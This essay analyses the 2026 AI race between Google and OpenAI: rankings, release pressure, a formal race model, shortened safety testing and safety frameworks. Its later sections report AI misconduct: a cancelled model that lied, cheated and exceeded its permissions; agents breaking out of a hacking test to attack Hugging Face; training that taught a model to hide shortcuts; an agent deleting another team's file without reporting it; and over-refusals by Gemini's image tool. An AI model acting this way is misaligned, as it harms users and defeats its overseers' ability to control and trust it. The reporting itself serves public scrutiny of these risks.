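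SemiAnalysis had a stake in this result because it had just had to withdraw a forecast about Google. But the benchmark probably favours Google in one respect, because safety filters stop the OpenAI and Anthropic models from attempting some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Kan and colleagues think this is why Neon came first in biology.

Google's best result was on Arena, where the public votes. Its two Gemini 4 models were tied at the top, and no OpenAI model was in the overall top ten. The lead was modest, since by Arena's formula Carbon would win about 53% of votes against Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 was too new to appear on the overall board. Kan and colleagues noted that some people on social media were calling Neon the best model in the world. They suggested that most users' problems are too easy to tell the top models apart, so people choose the one that is more pleasant to work with. This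 would explain why Google did better with voters than on hard tasks, though being pleasant to use is an advantage for a product.

A model can also lead the rankings without being able to replace skilled staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI.

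### What Google matched

Google made its biggest recovery in programming, the weakness Pichai had admitted in July. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from about 4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 64% with Carbon. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Carbon scored 59, behind only Opus 5.5 with 62. That put Google ahead of OpenAI on the index, and it stayed ahead after GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor.

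OpenAI did not lead in programming either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic led in programming in 2026, and Google had not caught up. When Arena's visitors compare web pages, Fable 5.2's rating is 70 points above Carbon's, which means it would win about 60% of votes between the two.

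When it came out, Carbon led four of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index: difficult academic questions, scientific research on a computer, factual knowledge and the automation of business processes. It did worse on long office projects, where models work through thousands of files and produce documents for a client. It scored 1,609 on these, behind Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about 200 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Google thus caught up first on tests with definite answers, and more slowly on work that depends on presentation and judgement.

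### How Google reaches people

Gupta predicted in 2023 that Google would win because it could put its model in front of more people. He was right about the reach. Most smartphones run Google's Android, and Google can preinstall the Gemini app on them and make Gemini the assistant that answers when the owner holds down a button. Google has also built Gemini into Chrome, the most widely used web browser, so users can ask about a page without opening another site. Search takes even less effort, because people type a question as usual and a Gemini model writes an answer above the links.

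OpenAI has to persuade each of these people to visit a website or install an app, while Google can give a new model to its existing users overnight. Google released Gemini 3 in Search on the day it announced the model (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). By contrast, Gemini Ultra reached the public two months after its announcement, and people had to pay to use it.

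The law limits this advantage. Judge Mehta's 2025 ruling in the search case let Google keep Chrome and Android but barred it from exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app. Google may pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but the phone maker may still install ChatGPT too.

In November 2025, Pichai wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that two billion people a month saw AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search, and 650 million used the Gemini app. The AI Overviews audience was more than twice the size of ChatGPT's reported audience, but most of those people had come to search and saw the summaries without asking for them. The Gemini app's users are therefore the better comparison with ChatGPT's. Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* described Google as getting closer on that measure but still behind.

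### A billion a month and 1.2 billion a week

A year later both figures were much higher. OpenAI said at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. Alphabet said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported.

These similar numbers cover different periods. A monthly count includes people who last used the product three weeks ago, whom a weekly count would miss. Every weekly user is also a monthly user, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably well above that.

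By the same reasoning, the Gemini app has between about 230 million and a billion weekly users. It would have a billion if all of its monthly users came back every week, and about 230 million in an average week if each used it in only one week of the month, because a month has about 4.3 weeks. OpenAI therefore has at least 200 million more weekly users than the Gemini app and may have several times as many, though OpenAI's total covers all its products and Google's covers only the app.

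Gemini's and OpenAI's audiences have grown at similar rates. Gemini's rose by 54% in a year, from 650 million, and OpenAI's rose by about half from the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. Most of Gemini's growth came while Google's models were falling behind, since the app was already close to a billion users by August 2026. This suggests that model rankings had little effect on which chatbot most people used, and that habit and convenience mattered more.

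Developers can switch more easily, because replacing the model in a program may take only a small change. Kan and colleagues cited developers' usage as evidence of Gemini's decline. The number of tokens Google processed for developers grew by 60% in the first quarter of 2026, from 10 billion to 16 billion a minute, but by only 38% in the second, to 22 billion. Google still added six billion tokens a minute in each quarter, so even developers were not leaving. It also earned money from some developers who preferred a competitor's model, because its cloud division sells access to Claude.

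## Why a close race brings release dates forward

By the autumn of 2026, a company that released the world's best model could expect to lose first place within weeks. Such short leads create release pressure, the incentive to release a model sooner because a rival has released one or is about to. Each extra week of testing delays the release and can greatly shorten the company's time in first place.

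### What two more weeks of testing cost

Suppose a company has a finished model that would take first place, and a competitor will release a better one in seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the models that led its index after GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of seven weeks. The company would lead for 49 days if it released its model today, but testing for another two weeks would cut that to 35 days, a loss of 29% (14 ÷ 49). GPT-4 led for 352 days, so the same delay would have shortened its lead by only 4%.

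| Model | Days at the top | Share lost by releasing two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 4% |
| o1 | 98 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 23% |
| Median model since GPT-4 | 49 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, if GPT-5.2 ended its lead | 23 | 61% |

In practice the company does not know when its competitor will release, so it could lose the whole lead by waiting. If rivals' releases come at random, with an even chance of one within seven weeks, a company that waits two weeks has an 18% chance (1 − 2^(−2/7)) of seeing a rival release first and never reaching first place.

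The loss looks much smaller when measured in capability. At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch index rises about half a point in two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any single score. The delayed model is as good as before, and its users would hardly notice the difference between it and the new leader. The company mainly loses the right to call its model the best.

### Whether customers care

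That right may not be worth much, because customers do not switch every time the ranking changes. Businesses sign contracts, their staff get used to a product, and they have to test a new model before relying on it. Gemini kept gaining users in 2026 while Google's models were falling behind.

Whether extra testing is worth a delay depends partly on how much revenue the top model adds. In an invented example, a company earns $200 million a week, and having the top model brings in 1% more. Delaying release by two weeks for testing then costs it $4 million. If the testing has a 1% chance of catching a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, it prevents $10 million of damage on average, so the delay is worthwhile. If having the top model brings in 10% more, the delay costs $40 million, which is more than the damage it prevents on average.

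A company may still release a model early when its customers are loyal and barely respond to rankings, because much of the damage may fall on other people. If the company would have to pay for only a fifth of that damage, the testing is worth $2 million to it but costs $4 million, so it would release the model early.

New customers, investors and researchers respond faster than existing customers do. New customers have no habits yet, and chatbots are still gaining many of them. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in July 2026 made some investors and researchers doubt Google. The objection about loyal customers is therefore a good reason to think release pressure is weaker than the 29% suggests, but not that it is absent.

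### A mathematical model of the race

Economists and philosophers had studied this problem before there were chatbots to compete over. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The journal AI and Society published the paper in 2016. Its rules are:

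- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI and wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

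The number e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

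1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains εse/μ.
3. Its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This only matters if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, all the teams choose complete safety.

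More teams raise the risk because of the third step. Lowering safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with more rivals the team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Hostility raises the risk through the second step, because a team that hates losing gains more from each extra bit of speed.

The risks a team takes also depend on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability takes few precautions if it is weak, because taking risks is its only chance of winning. A strong team can be more careful. If all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the gap between it and the second-best team. The leader lowers its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. The leader's safety is then the gap divided by e, up to a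 maximum of 1. At full hostility (e = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

The next table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
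| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, risk never falls as teams, hostility or knowledge increase, but at other values it sometimes does. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race slightly safer. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if skill matters little and hostility is low. At all values, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

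### Google and OpenAI in the race model

The race model's least realistic assumption for Google and OpenAI is that the race has a single, final winner. Google lost first place in April 2025 and took it back in November. In between, OpenAI still had customers and Google still earned money. Because much less is at stake in any one release than the model assumes, a company has less reason to take a large risk for it. The company also has to live with its reputation afterwards, and the model leaves out this reason for caution.

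However, repeated races can gradually weaken safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues described a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until they all reach the equilibrium. Companies that release models every few weeks have many more chances to make such cuts than teams in a single race.

Several other assumptions fit badly too:

- In the race model, a disaster is as bad as possible for everybody, including the team that causes it. A company can often repair a faulty chatbot after release, and outsiders may bear much of the harm in the meantime.
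- All teams are equally hostile to one another. Google sells large numbers of its chips to Anthropic and so profits from a rival's growth.
- Precautions always cost speed. Some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product, as OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 did.
- The teams' capabilities are independent. Real laboratories hire each other's researchers and read each other's papers, which keeps them closer together than chance would.

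Armstrong and colleagues suggested refining the model to include unequal hostility between teams, uncertain knowledge of capabilities and a race that unfolds over time. They also mentioned remedies, such as merging teams or building trust between them.

The result about the gap between the leader and the runner-up is useful here, although none of the percentages is a forecast for Google or OpenAI. A company risks losing its lead by waiting when a rival is right behind it, so it has less room to be careful than a company with a long lead. Rankings such as the Epoch index publicly show the gap between released models, but companies know far less about each other's unreleased ones.

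### Launches that fell close together

If release pressure is real, it should affect launch dates. But two launches a day apart are weak evidence of it, because companies now release models so often that many launches coincide by chance. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table includes 27 releases by nine companies between 27 January and 16 June 2026. Seven pairs of releases from different companies fell on the same day or on consecutive days, about the six or seven expected if the dates were random.

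Headlines tend to suggest a motive for a release even when none is documented. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its new model was better at certain coding tasks. That is a reason to buy the model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released it on 26 June. A release date is evidence of competitive pressure only if someone has documented why the company chose it.

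Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its new version of Bing, built on OpenAI's technology, the next day. On 1 February, O'Brien cited an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A spokesperson said at the time that Google was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. We can tell from the memo why Google wanted a chatbot soon, but not why it chose the day before Microsoft's event.

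Google's advertisement for Bard showed it wrongly claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. When journalists pointed this out on 8 February, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. A few more minutes of checking would have caught the mistake. Google had the time, but it hurried the announcement more than the product, which it did not open to the public until 21 March.

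The best-documented case is the release of GPT-4's image input in autumn 2023. OpenAI had shown in March that GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures, but for six months it gave the feature to only one company, Be My Eyes, which makes technology for blind and low-vision people. In September, The Information's *OpenAI Hustles to Beat Google to Launch 'Multimodal' LLM* reported that OpenAI was racing to release the feature more widely before Google released Gemini. Google had just let a small group of outside companies try Gemini.

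OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT on 25 September, ten weeks before Google presented Gemini 1.0. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and OpenAI may also have needed those six months to make the feature safe. Still, the source described a motive as well as a date, and the motive fits OpenAI's behaviour, since the company held the feature back until a competitor was close and then hurried to release it.

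OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's I/O conference. The evidence that it chose the date because of I/O is the timing, which is more persuasive here than usual. Google holds I/O once a year and announces the date well in advance. If OpenAI had picked a weekday between April and June at random, the chance of choosing the day before I/O would have been about one in 65. OpenAI probably wanted to present first, but it may have moved the presentation by only a few days, and the date doesn't show that it cut any work short.

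**GPT-5.2, December 2025.** Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's model had forced him to do this.

Its effect on the release date is less certain. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A few days earlier, The Verge had reported that the company had planned to release it later in the month but moved the date forward because of competition. At the launch, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week. Either way, pressure from Gemini 3 can explain only a small part of the timing. The two models came out 23 days apart, which is far too little time to build a model, so OpenAI must have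 done most of the work before it saw Gemini 3.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to its top model, GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol seven days later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that the new version scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol, one point below Astra, and cost 31% less per task. It came out on 29 September, a day after Artificial Analysis had ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 second on its index and a day before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

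No document shows that competition determined the release date of GPT-6.1 Sol, though it is an obvious explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as an upgrade that nearly matches Astra for a fifth of the price. A simpler explanation for the date is that OpenAI was holding its developer conference that day, as Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. One could suspect Google of timing Argon to follow that conference on equally little evidence.

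The first release is harder to explain than the second. OpenAI must have been far along with GPT-6.1 Sol when it released GPT-6 Sol, and a company without close competitors might have waited a week and skipped the weaker version. Perhaps, though, OpenAI releases each model when it is ready.

### Launches that companies held back

Companies have also delayed models while their rivals kept advancing. The most famous example is OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 before its release. This fits the theory of release pressure, because no other company was close to GPT-4 and OpenAI lost little by waiting. In 2026, six months would have been almost four times the median lead, and at the usual rate of progress a model held back that long would have lost about seven points relative to its rivals.

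Gemini Ultra's release fits the theory less well. Google was under great pressure in December 2023, but it delayed the public release for two more months of safety checks and tuning. It did publish Ultra's scores immediately, which brought headlines about beating GPT-4 before testing was finished.

Google failed to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer of 2026. By most accounts the model was not good enough, so this was probably not a third case of restraint. A company gains little by rushing out a model that would rank well below first place, and it may embarrass itself. The pressure to release is therefore strongest when a model would take the lead or come close.

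OpenAI provided two stronger counter-examples that year. In August it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model for that reason. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, replied that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 24 days after the Axios article. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first, with other customers to follow within days. The pause lasted about half as long as the median lead, but Astra still shared first place on the Epoch index that autumn.

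Later in September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed the news from The Wall Street Journal. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions. OpenAI gave up what was supposed to be a major improvement in the same week that Google drew level with it on one index. It may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, because few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact. But if release pressure were the only influence, OpenAI would have been expected to launch the model.

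Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google announced the model on 30 September but at first let only selected cybersecurity defenders use it, through its Fairwind Program. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that wider access would follow once Google was convinced that Argon was robust enough. Kavukcuoglu opened it to consumers, businesses and developers on 13 October.

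The restricted period lasted 13 days, close to the two weeks in the example above. It hurt Google less than a silent delay would have, because outsiders had already tested Argon and published its scores. It also gave defenders a head start on attackers. Google later restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days as well, but lost first place to Anthropic before the public could use the model.

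## What competition did to safety testing and disclosure

An early release does not prove that safety testing suffered, because a company can also save time by leaving out features or moving staff from other projects. The evidence that testing did suffer comes mostly from Google and OpenAI employees who spoke to journalists between 2023 and 2025.

### Staff accounts of hurried testing

In April 2023 Bloomberg published an article on Bard's launch based on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked staff to try the chatbot shortly before opening it to the public that March. One employee called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could get someone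 killed. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing products for harm, had overruled her staff's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns on to senior managers, who chose a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

Google clearly knew about these faults, but a few more months would probably not have fixed them, since every chatbot of the time invented facts. The company had become willing to accept more errors. According to The Star's copy of the report, employees said that before ChatGPT, worries about the technology's power and ethics had kept Google from building it into search and other major products.

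OpenAI's GPT-4o is a clearer case of haste, because managers set the launch date before testing started. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. The Sun Journal, which carried the article, described GPT-4o as the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new rules for such tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* attributes the story to three people, who said the safety team felt pressure to meet a May launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

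Windows Central reported that a spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a member of the team that ran the tests agreed the schedule had been squeezed. The White House said it expected companies to keep their voluntary promises about testing, but it could not force them to.

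Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, with good reason, since it scored less than three points above the original GPT-4 on the Epoch index. The short tests therefore probably missed no new dangers. They still set a bad precedent, because a company that has already sent out invitations to the launch party will only stop the launch for a very worrying test result.

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests had become normal at OpenAI. Eight people told the paper that testers now got days and that testing had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.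 Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model overnight and score the answers, but they only check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A skilled person may need weeks to find the others. One tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, by which time the model would already have been on sale under the 2025 schedule.

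Five days after the story appeared, OpenAI released o3, one of the models those testers were working on. o3 replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had its own problem with safety reporting, at the top of the Epoch index.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. OpenAI released o3 the same day, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had no public account of its safety during its whole first period as the world's best model.

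Google had called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and did not think it needed a model card yet. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, objects that the "preview" version Google released with the card was essentially the same model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part but did not name them.

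That August, 60 British legislators accused Google in an open letter of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune. They based the charge on promises that Google, OpenAI and 14 other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it, taking account of outside tests where appropriate;
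- set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable;
- hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds;
- explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

Fortune pointed out that Google had also promised, in Seoul and under an earlier G7 code, to report publicly on what its models can do and where they fall short.

Google replied to the legislators that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But the company told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. Any danger the institute found would therefore have been discovered too late to delay the launch.

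Whether Google broke its word depends on which commitment is in question. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing anything, so a card that came three weeks late did not violate it outright. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of the commitment on assessing risk. It says Google explicitly broke the commitment on outside involvement, because the company would not say whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked. The second charge is stronger, while the first is mainly an argument for writing deadlines into such promises, as the legislators asked Google to do.

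### Faults that users found

Faults found after a launch are another possible sign of poor testing. Google added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024 and switched off pictures of people three weeks later. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 or the founders of the United States had received pictures of people of various ethnicities. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google Search, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024) that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Pichai told staff that its responses were unacceptable, and Google did not begin to restore pictures of people until late August.

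A lack of testing might explain the fault, which came from a precaution and so can't be explained by a lack of concern about harm. Pictures of historical figures are an obvious request, and a few afternoons of trying them should have revealed the problem.

The evidence of haste is weaker for AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, because volunteers had been using an earlier version for a year. Google opened them to everybody in the United States on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Within days, people shared answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), Liz Reid, the head of Search, traced such advice to jokes on forums and a satirical article. She wrote that Google had made more than a dozen improvements, and that fewer than one in seven million queries with an AI Overview produced an answer that broke its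 content rules.

Even careful testing misses rare faults. If one answer in 100,000 is absurd, a tester who reads 10,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, but a hundred million searches will produce about a thousand, and people will share the funniest. Google could have reduced this risk by opening the feature to more people gradually, though close competition discourages companies from waiting.

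The best-documented failure was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good, but it had no specific test for flattery at the time. More days of the same testing would not have helped, since testers had already raised the concern and OpenAI gave it too little weight.

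### The rules companies set themselves

OpenAI and Google each have a written policy for deciding which risks should stop a release. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the AI summit in Seoul. In each, the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computers, and describes how capable a model must be to pose a severe risk. It tests new models against those thresholds and adds safeguards if a model reaches one. The companies set the thresholds in advance on the reasoning that managers judge risks more soberly when no launch is waiting.

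Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, according to its report to the OECD. Under the first version of its framework, Google aimed to test models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. That seemed frequent in 2024, but three months is now almost twice the median time a model stays in first place, so a company on that schedule could release a new leading model between rounds of tests.

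OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open entirely new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decision.

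This leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for the company's growth, who are overseen only by the board. The word "sufficiently" also gives them a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, concludes that the framework is a weak commitment because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The analysis also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

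That gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. Safety experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, that the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's own rules were supposed to make it pause their development. For hacking, the framework defines that level roughly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. A company under pressure can decide in its own favour whether a target like Hugging Face was well enough defended to count. OpenAI did pause parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra the following month.

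Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Such a company could no longer lawfully release a frontier model in California before publishing its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has since written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and the European Union's code of practice.

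The new document covers attempts to manipulate the public and influence elections. OpenAI had made testing for such risks voluntary in 2025, according to Fortune. The subject probably returned because the European code lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess, not because of competition or voluntary promises.

### If a rival is less careful

The 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework also contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets four conditions for doing so:

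1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the outside world have changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

When OpenAI published the clause, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that a race to the bottom was speeding up.

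A serious argument supports the clause. If a competitor already sells a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone who wants the instructions can get them there, so OpenAI's refusals protect few people. The refusals may also drive chemists with honest questions to the less careful company, and OpenAI would lose customers and influence.

The argument is strongest when the two models are equally useful to a criminal, but they seldom are. A stronger model may explain a difficult step that the weaker one gets wrong, and a chatbot with a billion users makes the answer available to far more people. The third condition is meant to account for these differences, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, while it is losing business.

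The fourth condition prevents the worst outcome. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams can respond to each other by cutting precautions step by step until none of them takes many. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's clause could not do this, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. They would cut precautions only in response to a third company with no such rule, and they would stop just above its level. The least careful developer with a dangerous model therefore determines how far everyone else's precautions can fall.

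That developer need not be a big rival. The best models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI, and users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If the gap stays that small, OpenAI could plausibly argue that a clause meant for exceptional cases applies routinely, within half a year of its first model reaching each new threshold.

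Other companies' policies contain similar exceptions. Under Google's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI's version is stricter than Google's in one useful respect, because it requires a public announcement. It still appears to be in force, since OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in the announcement of its newer governance document.

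### Evidence of growing care

None of these policies existed before 2023. OpenAI and Google wrote theirs while competing with each other, and Google has published more about safety as the race has become closer. In April 2025 it released a 145-page plan for making future AI systems safe. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* credits Google for the plan but disagrees with parts of it. In the same weeks, Google was already offering Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

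By October 2026 Google's disclosure was much better. It published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, on the day it opened that model to the public. The report covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes sections on independent testing. One section examines whether the model recognised tests and did badly on purpose. Another concludes that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, although it automated some parts.

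Google also disclosed an embarrassing mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google, trying to discourage shortcuts, accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In effect, the training taught it to hide what it was doing. A company concerned only with its image would have kept quiet, and competitors who read the paper can now avoid the same error.

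The length of Argon's report doesn't prove that the testing was thorough, and Google wrote it about its own product. But the report was longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's card even though competition hadn't eased, so competition doesn't always reduce disclosure. Google published it four weeks before losing its newly regained first place on one index, at a time when models held the lead for less time than ever. The new laws, the summer's break-ins and questions from business customers may all have encouraged Google to disclose more.

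### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

Outside tests are a better check than a company's account of itself. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent appears to succeed without properly doing the job, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or doing something it had no right to do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report this.

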